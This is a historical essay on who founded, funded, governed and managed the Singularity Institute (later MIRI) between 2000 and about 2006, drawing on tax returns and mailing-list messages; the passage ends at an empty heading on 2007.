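# The Co-founders, Executives and Funders Who Built the Singularity Institute

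## The institute and the kinds of work that built it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity, in July 2000 to build a machine more intelligent than any human. In its first few years the institute turned to the dangers of such a machine, and from 2013, under its present name of Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it gave most of its effort to mathematical research on them. People other than Yudkowsky funded the institute and, for most of its history, managed it. Yet most people who have heard of it know it through Yudkowsky, its best-known writer and researcher, and many accounts name Yudkowsky as the sole founder. Letters, tax filings and internal documents show a good deal about who did which part of the work, so they can be used to test founder-centered accounts, which explain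 an organization mainly by one founder's ideas and efforts.

On its history page, MIRI names all three as founders and gives the original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". By the same account, Yudkowsky came to see between 2000 and 2003 that giving such a machine human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later funded MIRI, says the institute spent the following years mainly on outreach: public writing, efforts to influence intellectuals, and help in hosting the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on future technology. Technical research became the main activity only in 2013. The two accounts can be reconciled, since much of what Yudkowsky produced in the years between was essays for a general reader.

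The institute had a modest income of $914,898 in 2010 and about $1.6 million in 2012, according to tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. In 2014 it had eight employees.

### The singularity and Friendly AI

The singularity is a predicted point at which machines become able to improve their own intelligence, with each improvement making the next easier, until they are far beyond human understanding or control. An encyclopedia entry, *Singularity Institute* (2011), traces the idea, which it also calls the "intelligence explosion", to the mathematician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge. The institute called the machine that would start this process a "seed AI", meaning a program able to understand and rewrite itself.

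Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's early term for a superhumanly intelligent machine whose designers have given it benevolent goals. His long June 2001 paper, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated benevolence as a matter of design and described the features and mental architecture that would produce it. The Singularity Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* later added the condition that the benevolent motives be "reliably stable under self-improvement", because a machine that can rewrite itself might also rewrite its goals.

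Together the two ideas explain why a handful of people thought a charity was worth starting. If the singularity was likely, and if its outcome depended heavily on how the first machine to pass human level was built (as another encyclopedia entry, *Yudkowsky* (2005), summarized the institute's belief), then a small group that built that machine well could affect everything that came after. In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, from April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that the long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the seed AI. The same notice already listed Friendly AI among the institute's research subjects. The turn toward danger was therefore less sudden than a short history makes it seem, since the founders wanted a benevolent machine early on. By about 2003, Yudkowsky had changed his estimate of how hard it would be to get one.

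### How a US charity works

A US charity usually begins as a corporation. One or more people file papers with a state government, which then recognizes a new legal person that can hold money, sign contracts and outlive its founders. Yudkowsky and the Atkinses incorporated the institute under Georgia's nonprofit law on July 27, 2000, according to an early web page of the institute that Issa Rice quotes in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology. The office moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, but MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the tax return for 2024, still lists Georgia as the state of legal domicile.

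A newly incorporated organization still needs an exemption from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code to be a charity for federal tax purposes. The exemption frees it from income tax on its charitable work and lets donors deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The Singularity Institute announced its exemption in April 2001 and only then began to accept donations.

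Nobody owns a charity, and final authority lies with its board of directors, who vote on major decisions, choose the senior manager and approve that person's pay. The executive director answers to the board for staff, money and plans. Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* reproduces the institute's 2014 return, in which such a person has "ultimate responsibility for implementing the decisions of the organization's governing body". Founding a charity doesn't by itself give someone lasting power, so a founder who wants a say in it ten years later needs a seat on the board, a post on the staff, or the confidence of the people who have them.

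The main public record of all this is Form 990, the yearly return in which a charity reports its income, spending and officers' pay. Smaller organizations may file a shorter, less detailed version, Form 990-EZ. Brandon Reinhart (2011), in *SIAI – An Examination*, went through the institute's returns and found the short form for 2002, 2003, 2004 and 2008 and the full one for 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009. Under the IRS instructions for the 2000 forms, anyone may inspect a charity's return, but the schedule of contributors is open only for certain political organizations. A reader can therefore usually find out who sat on the board and what the manager earned, but a donor's name may appear only if the donor or the institute chose to disclose it. MIRI's web page *Transparency and Financials* links to its returns from 2000 to 2022 and refers readers to a list of people who gave $5,000 or more and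 wanted acknowledgment.

The returns also contain mistakes. The 2014 return lists California as the legal domicile, while the 2024 return lists Georgia. The returns are still better evidence than memory, because the charity completes them within a year or two of the events and an officer signs them under penalty of perjury.

### Six kinds of contribution

Ten months before the incorporation, Yudkowsky (1999) asked a mailing list about the early days of the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, two older nonprofits with an interest in future technology. In the message, *History of ExI and Foresight?*, he asked who founded them, how large the first group was, how they incorporated, where they found their early funders and volunteers, and what their charters contained. He added that he was promising nothing and only wanted to learn what starting an institute involved. He was already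 treating founding, incorporating and funding as separate matters.

A slightly longer division, into six kinds of contribution, covers the institute's whole history:

- Conceiving the purpose: working out what the organization is for, and persuading the first few others that it is worth having.
- Incorporating: creating the legal person and taking on the first formal duties toward it.
- Funding: giving the money. Asking other people for money belongs under managing.
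- Governing: sitting on the board and making the decisions that only a board can make.
- Managing: hiring, accounting, fundraising, planning, and seeing that what the board has decided gets done.
- Doing the research: producing the papers, proofs and essays for which the organization exists.

Incorporating, funding, governing and managing together make up organizational work. One person can of course contribute in several ways at once, and Yudkowsky did.

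The word "founder" is ambiguous because it fits any of the first three items on the list. Suppose Ruth writes a pamphlet arguing that her county should save its old apple varieties. Tom reads it and files the papers for an orchard trust, and Mei gives $20,000 for the first lease of land. A local reporter could correctly call any of them the founder. Ruth had the idea, and the trust would not legally exist without Tom or have any trees without Mei's money. But if Ruth goes on to write popular books about apples, later reporters will have heard of her and not the other two, and they will gradually come to use "the founder" to mean Ruth.

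The IRS treats founding a charity and giving it a lot of money as different roles. In its questions about business dealings between a charity and its insiders, Form 990 lists "creator or founder" and "substantial contributor" as separate categories, alongside officers, directors and key employees. These categories are meant to catch self-dealing, not to assign credit, and the same person can be both a founder and a substantial contributor. The form doesn't distinguish the person who had the idea from the person who filed the papers, since one category covers both.

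MIRI's 2014 return gives a rough measure of how much organizational work a research charity needs, even in a year when it was deliberately putting research first. Of $947,787 in total spending, MIRI classed $480,755 as management, $418,511 as program work (research and outreach) and $48,521 as fundraising. The management figure overstates the usual share because it includes $107,971 in legal fees, without which program work would have been the larger item. It also includes nearly all the rent. Even with generous corrections, a large part of the money went on things that readers of the research papers would never see.

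### Who held which post

The table lists the main posts from 2000 to 2015. Most of the dates come from the wiki chronology, and a few come from documents of the time. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives Yudkowsky's title as research fellow, meaning that the institute paid him to do research, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) gives him the same title. *Singularity Summit* (GiveWell, 2010), a blog post by an outside charity evaluator, mentions a conversation with Michael Vassar and identifies him as the institute's president.

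| Post | Holder | From | Until | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research fellow | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2002 or earlier | 2013 or later | Yudkowsky; Hanson and Yudkowsky |
| Executive director | Tyler Emerson | March 2004 | early 2009 | Timelines |
| Advocacy director, later media director | Michael Anissimov | April 2004 | January 2013 (possibly with a break) | Timelines |
| Director of research | Ben Goertzel | 2007 | 2010 | Timelines |
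| President | Michael Vassar | February 2009 | 2012 | Timelines; GiveWell |
| Chief compliance officer, then chief operating officer | Amy Willey Labenz | December 2009 | about December 2012 | Timelines |
| Executive director | Luke Muehlhauser | November 2011 | mid-2015 | Timelines |
| Board chairman | Edwin Evans | 2014 or earlier | after 2015 | ProPublica |
| Board member and secretary | Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2014 or earlier | after 2015 | ProPublica |
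| Executive director | Nate Soares | June 2015 | after 2015 | Timelines |

Yudkowsky is not listed as executive director or president, although in 2014 the institute paid him $113,371 in salary and benefits, compared with $71,434 for Muehlhauser, who was managing it. Yudkowsky also had influence through his seat on the board, where he was the only one of the five voting members that year with a salary from the institute. Vassar, who had given up the presidency two years earlier, still helped govern the institute as another voting member.

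After Emerson left in early 2009, the institute's senior manager held the title of president, and the chronology lists no executive director until Muehlhauser's appointment in November 2011. At the end of that year the institute had both a president and an executive director.

The table has the fewest entries for the earliest years. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still writing to supporters about the need for an executive director, and Emerson did not take the post until nearly a year later. Christian Rovner had started as volunteer coordinator in September 2002. Otherwise, the three people who had incorporated the institute seem to have managed it.

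### The mission on the tax return

Every return has a space for the organization's purpose. The institute changed its entry three times, and Timelines gives the wording from each.

From 2000 to 2006, the institute's only stated purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2007 it still meant to develop such a machine, now described as "safe, stable and self-modifying", but it also aimed to support new research and foster a community of researchers, neither of which required building anything. The 2010 version moved a little further from building AI. The institute would now develop "the theory and particulars" of a safe self-improving AI, and would otherwise try to raise humanity's chances of surviving future technology, a goal broad enough to cover almost any work on large risks.

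In 2013 MIRI's stated purpose became to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", whoever created it. The entry lists four activities: research, raising awareness, giving advice and, "as necessary", implementing such an intelligence with humane and stable goals. Building one had been the whole mission in 2000 and was now a fallback. The entry has not changed since 2013, and the return for 2024 still includes a misprint that offers advice to "leasers and laypeople", presumably meaning leaders.

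These entries were slow to reflect what people at the institute thought. The Singularity Institute's 2011 strategic plan already described its task as ensuring that the effects of advanced machine intelligence "are beneficial for society", which is close to the 2013 mission, but the return for that year kept the 2010 wording. The 2007 version appeared while Emerson was executive director, the 2010 version under Vassar and the 2013 version under Muehlhauser. The changes in wording may therefore be linked to the changes in manager, but the dates alone cannot establish who drafted each version. It could have been the manager, the board or Yudkowsky.

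## Brian and Sabine Atkins as co-founders and first funders, 2000 to 2002

On June 8, 2000, seven weeks before the Singularity Institute was incorporated, Brian Atkins told a mailing list that he was now supporting Yudkowsky's research "indefinitely". Atkins was a 25-year-old investor in Atlanta who had sold an internet company nearly two years earlier, and he was about to marry Sabine Stoeckel, whom he had met on the same list. The couple formed the institute with Yudkowsky that July, served as directors, and funded his research post until the autumn of 2002.

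### Who they were

The list belonged to the Extropians, a movement of people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later became the institute's director of research, described their outlook in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) as a fusion of technological optimism and libertarian politics. He thought that most of them wanted little or no government. Brian and Sabine met on the list in December 1998. Brian also met Yudkowsky there, according to the 2005 encyclopedia entry *Yudkowsky*.

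Most of what we know about Brian's money comes from his own account. When a newcomer posting as "altamira" asked what Brian was doing to further the cause, Brian Atkins (2000), in *Re: Are you an extropian?*, replied that he had founded and sold Hypermart.net in 1997 and 1998. He had then helped to start a group of angel investors in Atlanta, who put their own money into very young companies, and he now spent most of his time studying investments. He had given $10,000 each to the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute. He hoped to give more as his investments grew, but for now was "content to let my money work for me".

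Hypermart hosted small businesses' websites for free. It had more than 60,000 members and was adding about 400 a day when go2net, which owned a group of popular websites, bought it, according to InternetNews' *go2net Acquires Hypermart Business Hosting Service* (1998). The companies did not disclose the price. They accounted for the deal as a "pooling of interests", which American rules then allowed only when the buyer paid almost entirely in its own shares, so Hypermart's owners probably received go2net stock. The news item does not mention Atkins. The only evidence for his part in the company is his own statement on a public list less than two years after the sale, and he did not say how much he had made.

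In *Re: extropian investment club*, Brian Atkins (1999) warned other list members in August 1999 that the hard part was finding companies early enough, since a company that had put out a real press release had probably already moved on to the large venture funds. He also thought investors needed to meet and question a company's managers before they could be confident enough to invest. Yudkowsky's project was at an early stage in the first half of 2000, consisting of some long documents on a personal website and a mailing list for people who shared the goal.

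Sabine had married by the time she introduced herself to the Extropians on September 14, 2000. In *Introducing another Atkins*, Sabine Atkins (2000) wrote that she was 30, came from Fürth in Bavaria and had moved to the United States in July. She was a foreign language correspondent (in Germany, an office job handling business letters in other languages) who was switching to web development and system administration, and she was "one of the directors" of the Singularity Institute. She had subscribed to the list since the end of 1998 but had written very little, always under her maiden name. In January 2000, for example, Stoeckel (2000), in *Re: Transhuman homepage index*, thanked another member for including her website in a directory. According to Timelines, she was still Sabine Stoeckel when the three founders incorporated the institute.

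Samantha Atkins, who also wrote on the same lists, was not related to Brian or Sabine. She was a programmer with about twenty years' experience who joined the Extropians list in September 2000, and she told its members that she and Brian just shared a fairly common surname. Anyone searching the archives for "S. Atkins" could easily confuse her with Sabine and attribute a critic's doubts about the singularity to one of the founders.

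### From a plan to a corporation

Yudkowsky had published the idea of an institute before Brian Atkins is known to have paid for anything connected with it. He released version 1.0 of *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a long strategy document, on January 1, 2000, after telling a smaller mailing list about it the previous September. It set out how to build a seed AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005, before anyone could use nanotechnology to destroy humanity. He expected the job to be far too large for one team. Under his plan, volunteers would develop the core software in the open, companies would build an industry on top of it, and a nonprofit "Singularity Institute" would pay for the first prototype and the final development project.

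He had practical reasons for wanting a nonprofit. The work would go faster if people did it full time, running the finished program on rented supercomputers would be expensive, and donors needed somewhere to send money, preferably with a tax deduction. At first the institute would employ one or two developers. With a major sponsor or successful grant applications, it might grow to a couple of dozen people, including some for publicity.

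Yudkowsky thought grants from private foundations might be the best hope for funding at the start, and he expected Silicon Valley millionaires to become the main source later. He did not count on small donors, because even charities that sought small gifts typically got 80 percent of their money from a few large ones. The first money came instead from an individual in Atlanta, and foundations played no visible part.

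The plan covered technology at much greater length than how to set up an office. Yudkowsky's announcement, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, listed the size of each part in kilobytes. The part on getting the institute started was 5 kilobytes, and the part on what to do if nanotechnology came first was 28.

His ideas about how to build the machine then changed quickly. In May 2000 he rushed out a new version of his technical paper, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, for a Foresight Institute gathering, and on September 1 he marked large parts of the January plan obsolete. He now thought a private team might be able to design a seed AI with fewer resources, without the volunteers or the industry. This probably made the institute easier to start. Creating an industry would have required a lot of money at once, but starting with a single theorist required only that person's living costs, which Brian Atkins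 was already covering.

The institute's early web page dates the incorporation to July 27, 2000, but the *Yudkowsky* entry gives July 22. July 27 is more likely to be the legal date, because the institute stated it and because July 22 was a Saturday, when a state office would not normally file papers. The founders may have signed something or met that Saturday, or the entry may be wrong. The entry also leaves out Sabine, naming only Yudkowsky and the "internet entrepreneur" Brian Atkins.

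Within about two months of the institute's founding, Goertzel wrote an essay that traced it to discussions on Yudkowsky's mailing list and mentioned neither of the Atkinses. The omission is weak evidence about who did what, because the essay was a general portrait of the Extropians and gave the institute only part of a sentence. But it does show that, from the beginning, an outsider could learn of the institute through Yudkowsky's writing without learning who had funded it.

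Yudkowsky did at least some of the founders' paperwork after the institute was incorporated. Six days after incorporation, Yudkowsky (2000), in *Research Fellowship rules?*, told the Extropians that several people had advised the institute to avoid having employees if it could. That left two ways to pay him, as a contractor or through a fellowship. He asked whether the institute had to withhold tax from a fellowship, whether he should pay quarterly or at the end of the year, and whether he could deduct health insurance. Altamira, who had been arguing with Brian about money in June, offered to help and warned Yudkowsky that the tax authorities would look at the substance of the arrangement, whatever its label. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Research Fellowship rules?*, replied that he already knew that. He had looked into the legal differences and concluded that "fellowship" was the best description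 until the institute launched a project with several programmers.

The exchange explains Yudkowsky's title of "research fellow," which he kept for most of the institute's history. He and his advisers chose the academic-sounding title as a way for a very small charity to pay one person without becoming an employer.

The tax exemption took a little over eight months, and Yudkowsky (2001) announced it to the list on April 8, 2001, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* Supporters could now make tax-deductible gifts to the institute, one of the main things the plan had called for. Until then, the institute had depended on people willing to help without a tax deduction.

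### What Brian Atkins argued in public

Brian signed his list messages as a director of the institute and answered members' questions on its behalf. In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, an artist prominent among the Extropians, asked whether the institute meant to study the coming singularity and find ways of dealing with it, or to "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky answered that it was doing neither: "We're here to build the superintelligence". Brian Atkins (2000), in *Re: Simplify!*, did not dispute this and added that John Smart, who had a website called Singularity Watch, was working on the "other stuff", by which he meant spreading the idea and tracking its spread, researching the singularity and, eventually, holding conferences.

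So two of the three directors described an institute that would build a machine and leave most public persuasion to others, but that division did not last. By April 2001 the institute was beginning to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects, as Yudkowsky wrote in the notice of its tax exemption. From 2006 it held its own yearly conference.

Brian's clearest statement about safety came the following month, in an argument over whether people should give money to the Extropy Institute. Yudkowsky had defended such gifts by supposing that the institute spent $1 million over its whole existence and raised the chance of a good singularity by a hundredth of one percent. With about six billion people alive, that would equal 600,000 lives, or six lives for every ten dollars. He got the same figure by supposing that the institute made the singularity happen four days sooner, since roughly 150,000 people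 died each day. Samantha Atkins replied that she hoped he was joking. She said it was not at all clear whether the singularity would save lives or destroy them, and that the work had to be much broader than racing toward it.

Brian Atkins (2000) replied to her in *Re: JOIN THE EXI!* that when Yudkowsky spoke of the singularity "he means a friendly one". He then gave a different reason for valuing the Extropy Institute. He argued that without discussions like those on its list, AI researchers would do "clueless stuff" that was much more likely to end badly. He admitted that they did so anyway, but thought that some were waking up to "the all important friendly AI issue".

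This reply only partly meets the objection. Samantha Atkins had asked whether a good outcome was likely, and saying that a friend intends one does not settle that. But Brian's case for the Extropy Institute was more cautious than Yudkowsky's arithmetic, half of which had rested on speed. Brian counted the safety of the result as the benefit and treated careless researchers as a danger, so at least one board member was worrying about badly designed AI within three months of the incorporation.

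It is harder to say how far these views were his own. He was using Yudkowsky's vocabulary, and the messages are a few lines long and not backed by anything like the plan or the technical papers. They are good evidence that he understood the purpose of what he was funding and would defend it under his own name, but not that he shaped it.

Brian could be abrupt on the list. In April 2001 he called one member, John Marlow, a troll and said he would filter out his messages. Marlow answered that the most disturbing thing he had seen on the list was Brian's title at the institute. Sabine Atkins (2001), in *jm and his worries*, told Marlow that people like him were the reason "we want to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity", so that each side could float off in its own bubble. She wrote that Brian was friendly but did not turn the other cheek.

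### Twenty-four thousand dollars and a place to live

Yudkowsky described the terms of the Atkinses' support in a letter he posted on November 7, 2002, when the support was ending. The letter, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship* (Yudkowsky, 2002), quoted an announcement by Brian and then explained Yudkowsky's own position. The fellowship had been worth $24,000 a year, and the Atkinses had also let him live rent-free on property they owned. He guessed that he would need about $32,000 a year to be as well off as before, which puts the value of the housing at roughly $8,000 a year. He could survive on $24,000 but would probably have to give up conferences.

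If the Atkinses paid at that rate from August 2000 through October 2002, the stipend came to $54,000 and the whole package to about $72,000. The total may differ, since the rate could have changed and they may have made other gifts. Either way, the sum is small compared with the institute's income a decade later, but it paid for more than two years of full-time work by its only researcher, who in that time published *Creating Friendly AI* and a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*.

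Brian wrote that he and Sabine could no longer support the institute materially because of "a long series of personal financial issues", but stressed that they still thought it well worth helping. He did not say what the issues were. In June 2000 he had expected to give more as his investments grew, and the collapse in internet share prices since then may have contributed. They would continue to help in ways that did not involve money, and both would stay on the board.

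Brian also reassured readers that the change should not affect the institute's plans or the donations in its main fund, even though its only researcher was about to lose his income. He could write this because the institute did not pay Yudkowsky from that fund. Yudkowsky was a director as well as a research fellow, so he had a vote in an organization that was paying him. The law allowed this, but the institute had chosen to pay his fellowship only from gifts that the donor had specifically released for that purpose. If a supporter sent $500 without instructions, the money went into the main fund and could not be used to pay him, however much had built up there.

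The rule protected donors, and it protected Yudkowsky from the suspicion that he had helped set up a charity to pay himself. It also meant the institute could be growing while its research was in danger. The *Yudkowsky* entry calls 2002 the institute's best year so far and claims that its funding had doubled every year since it began. It gives no figures and seems to have been written by a supporter, but if it is even roughly right, the institute was raising more money than ever in the year Yudkowsky had to appeal for his living expenses.

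An earlier major donor, whom Yudkowsky did not name, had given enough to continue the fellowship for the four months from November 2002 through February 2003, which would have cost $8,000 at the old rate. The Atkinses were therefore no longer the only people making large gifts. After February, Yudkowsky meant to live on his savings until they reached a "danger point", and then look for a job that left him some mental energy for the institute. He said he would consider this outcome a failure, because nobody could realistically do the work part-time.

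### The need for a manager

Yudkowsky now had to find a new donor. In his January 2000 plan, foundations had been the best early prospect, but by his November 2002 appeal he thought most of the big ones were unsuitable. He thought their fields of interest were too narrow for a project like his, they took many months to decide, and their committees were "afraid of looking foolish to each other". He still hoped for money from the Ashoka Foundation, having asked someone to consider nominating him, and from small foundations where one or two founders could decide quickly. But he thought individuals were the most likely source.

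The cryptographer Hal Finney suggested on the same day that a university degree would give Yudkowsky more credibility and make it easier to raise money. Yudkowsky (2002), in *The nature of academia*, disagreed, pointing to Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, who had followed all the rules and, as far as Yudkowsky could tell, had gained nothing by it. Finney's advice was reasonable for anyone who wanted grants, and rejecting it made the institute more dependent on private donors, whom somebody would have to find and keep informed.

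At the time that person was Yudkowsky. He was asking for lists of small foundations, telling supporters which suggestions would be useful and explaining the rules on gifts. This took time from the research the fellowship was supposed to support. Brian and Sabine had offered to keep helping, but neither the announcement nor the appeal made them responsible for replacing the money.

On April 30, 2003, about two months after the stopgap gift was due to run out, Yudkowsky posted an update on the institute to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and other far-reaching technologies. According to Timelines' summary, he discussed the need for an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on the theory and practice of rationality. The chronology suggests that this became the Sequences, the long series of essays he finished in 2009.

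Losing the Atkinses' support may have pushed Yudkowsky toward looking for a manager, although the summary of the April message does not connect the two. The institute would probably have needed one anyway to hire programmers. The appeal of the previous November shows that, without a manager, one person was trying both to produce the research and to raise the money for it. The institute had no manager until Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004. Later that year, the Fellowship Challenge Grant fundraiser brought in $35,000 in about three months, slightly more than the yearly sum Yudkowsky had hoped to find in 2002.

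### How well "co-founder" fits

The Atkinses did not contribute in the same ways, as the table shows for each of the six kinds of contribution.

| Contribution | Brian Atkins | Sabine Atkins |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the purpose | Discussed it with Yudkowsky and defended it in public | One joking remark about accelerating the singularity |
| Incorporating | Yes | Yes, as Sabine Stoeckel |
| Funding | From June 2000 or earlier until autumn 2002 | Jointly with Brian until autumn 2002 |
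| Governing | Director from 2000 until at least November 2002 | Director from 2000 until at least November 2002 |
| Managing | Answered questions about the institute | No direct evidence |
| Doing the research | No evidence | No evidence |

Yudkowsky has the strongest claim to the idea, since he had published a plan for a nonprofit called the "Singularity Institute" nearly seven months before it was incorporated. The *Yudkowsky* entry attributes the founding to "extended discussions" between him and Brian. Those discussions could have begun before the plan, because Brian was already on the Extropians list in 1999. But the entry dates from five years later and does not say what Brian contributed to the discussions.

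The Atkinses can be called co-founders because both took part in creating the corporation and became directors. They also kept their seats after November 2002, when they could no longer give money and a patron might well have left. The earliest support that Brian mentioned was for Yudkowsky's research, before the institute existed. Had he done nothing more, "first funder" would be the better term, since a foundation that gives a young charity its first grant does not usually become its co-founder.

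How much the institute depended on the Atkinses is less clear. Another donor had four months' funding ready as soon as they withdrew, which suggests that by 2002 others could replace them for a while. In 2000, though, the institute had no tax exemption, no public donations and no record of work to show a foundation. Without Brian's support, Yudkowsky might have found another backer among the Extropians, or he might have gone on writing without an institute for some years.

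The formal evidence for Sabine's role is as good as it is for Brian's. She was one of the three incorporators, and she was still signing as a director in June 2001, in a message thanking her hosts after an Extropian gathering (Sabine Atkins, 2001, *Re: Ex-post-extro*). The November 2002 announcement lists her as a supporter and a continuing board member. The money seems to have come from Brian's business and investments, at least at first, but the housing was on property that Yudkowsky described as belonging to both of them.

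Almost nothing is known about what Sabine Atkins did as a director. Her surviving messages are mostly about other things. In April 2001, she announced a private mailing list called PosthumanLounge, where people interested in futurist philosophies could arrange meetings and dates (Sabine Atkins, 2001, *New mailinglist*). She also had a website, FemmeToFuture, for women interested in the future. She was learning web development, but nothing in these messages suggests that she looked after the institute's website, or that she joined the board only to fill a seat.

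## Tyler Emerson and the first full-time management, 2004 to 2009

Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004 and was the first person other than the founders to run the institute. Yudkowsky had needed to ask supporters for his own living expenses in November 2002, and eighteen months later Emerson was asking on his behalf. In *The SIAI Voice by the Singularity Institute*, the first issue of a bulletin for supporters, Emerson (2004) appealed for large donors who would match up to $10,000 in gifts toward a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. Emerson stayed for almost five years, longer than either Vassar or Muehlhauser after him.

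### The appointment

Emerson's announced duty was "guiding the Institute". He would focus on management, planning, marketing and "relationship fundraising", which means building long-term ties with donors. He was also to build a larger and more cohesive community with the resources to develop Friendly AI. He was the first person at the institute whose whole job was organizational work rather than research.

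According to the *Yudkowsky* entry, Emerson had already helped John Smart organize the first Accelerating Change Conference, a futurist meeting at Stanford University. In 2000, Brian Atkins had been happy to leave conferences and publicity to Smart.

The post was probably paid and full time from the start, but the evidence is thin. The *Yudkowsky* entry, from November 2005, calls Emerson the institute's "second full-time employee" and dates the hiring to March 11, 2004, a week after the announcement date in the bulletin. The first employee was presumably Yudkowsky. The bulletin mentions neither pay nor hours, and the institute had little money for salaries. The gifts it listed for March and April 2004 totaled about $9,000, including $7,000 from Edwin Evans, who later chaired the board. At that rate the institute would have received about $55,000 a year, enough for two very modest salaries.

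The tax returns do not settle what Emerson was paid in the first two years. Reinhart, in *SIAI*, found that the institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants until 2005 and reported salaries for its key officers only from 2006. Emerson may have received a small wage under another heading, or he may have worked for less than a wage.

### Advocacy and the move to California

On April 7, 2004, a month after his own appointment, Emerson announced Michael Anissimov as advocacy director. Anissimov had volunteered for two years and would now represent the institute at conferences and write for a wider audience. He began part time.

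Their first campaign used the Hollywood film *I, Robot*, due in July. The film took its name from Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that obey three built-in laws against harming people. Asimov often wrote about how the laws could fail, and the institute wanted readers to ask whether such rules could make a machine moral. In the bulletin, Emerson asked for designers and writers, and for promoters who could get the campaign's website high in search results. The site opened two days before the film, and the popular technology site Slashdot linked to it.

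Until then the institute had mostly published long papers for people who were already interested. The campaign was a different kind of work, and it suited the institute in 2004 because the AI project could not start. According to the same bulletin, the design for the machine was nearly complete but the theory of how to make it friendly was not, and the institute would not begin any project that might endanger humanity until it had proved that the net result would be good. The development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. A manager could do little to speed up the theory, but he could find supporters and money in the meantime.

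Volunteers still did much of the work. They met in an online chat room every Sunday evening to plan, and Emerson singled out Christian Rovner for making progress eight weeks in a row. Another volunteer, Michael Roy Ames, formed a Canadian branch that year so Canadians could get tax relief on their donations.

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to Silicon Valley in February 2005. Emerson settled in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in nearby Santa Clara, and Anissimov followed in August, when he became a full-time employee. In a notice preserved on LessWrong's reference page *The SF Bay Area*, the institute said the move should bring "better contact with donors" and help it find team members and collaborators. Atlanta had made sense while Brian Atkins, who lived there, was paying for the research and housing Yudkowsky, but by 2005 dozens of donors and supporters lived around Silicon Valley.

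It isn't clear whether Emerson, Yudkowsky or the board proposed the move. That December, Peter Thiel, a technology investor, began matching other people's gifts, and the first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford the following May. The institute might have managed both from Georgia, but with more difficulty.

### Money and names

The growth in the institute's fundraising is easiest to see in the size of its matching challenges. In 2004 Emerson was looking for $10,000 in matching pledges, and one supporter had promised $2,000. In the winter of 2005 to 2006, Thiel backed a challenge with a $100,000 limit, which the institute reached.

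Its reserves also grew, from about $32,000 at the end of 2004 to either $165,000 or $95,000 a year later. The higher figure comes from the 2005 return, and the lower from the opening balance on the 2006 return. In *SIAI*, Reinhart suggests that whoever prepared the figures left out some of the program spending for 2005, and concludes that no money was missing.

Emerson's institute also recruited well-known advisers. In October 2004 it announced an advisory board, whose members lend their reputation and advice but have no vote. The first two were Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, and Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute. Aubrey de Grey, who studies aging, joined later that year, as did Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose books had done much to popularize the singularity. Thiel became an adviser in February 2006.

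### The view from Fight Aging!

Fight Aging! is a website that promotes research into longer healthy life. In April 2006 its writer, known as Reason, recommended the institute to readers as a model of how to advance a cause. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* called the institute's change under Emerson "from a force-of-will personal venture to professional advocacy and position group" quite impressive. Reason thought the change had culminated in the recruitment of Thiel, and that Thiel's reputation as an investor would count for a lot with other rich people.

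Emerson wrote in to say that the post could give the false impression that he alone had brought Thiel in. He explained that Thiel had become involved partly because he was impressed by the institute's vision, "and especially by Yudkowsky's work". Reason added the correction to the post.

This is the most favorable contemporary judgment of Emerson, and it comes from a friend of the institute. Reason supported the Methuselah Foundation, a charity for longevity research, and wrote a year later that it shared major donors, volunteers and supporters with the institute. Reason would therefore have known the institute fairly well and had an interest in its success. Reason also praised things visible from outside, such as a patron and a conference. An outsider could not easily have seen whether the accounts were in order or the staff well managed.

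In the comments under the same post, someone named Kip complained that the institute seemed determined to bring about an event its own members feared, and quoted its website, which gave its purpose as "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson replied that he was not confident the outcome would be good. He conceded that some of the website was "four or five years out of date" and hoped to revise it after the conference and some new hires, if that was the best use of the staff's time. Two years into his tenure, the website still carried a statement of purpose from about 2002. This counts against the description "professional", although a staff of three with a conference a few weeks away had reasons to put off the revision.

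In a comment that is almost certainly his, Emerson argued that to find out whether Friendly AI was possible, the institute first had to acquire "knowledge, skills, contacts, awareness, legitimacy" so that it could hire and fund extremely gifted researchers. In 2003, Yudkowsky had wanted to attract such people by writing a book, whereas Emerson set out to build an organization that they would want to join. The institute ended up pursuing both plans.

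Reason's judgment is best taken as good evidence that the institute looked much more professional by 2006, and weaker evidence that Emerson caused this. He was managing the institute when it changed, and most of the changes were in work that his job covered. But Emerson himself, in his correction, credited Yudkowsky's research with part of the biggest success.

### The expansion of 2007

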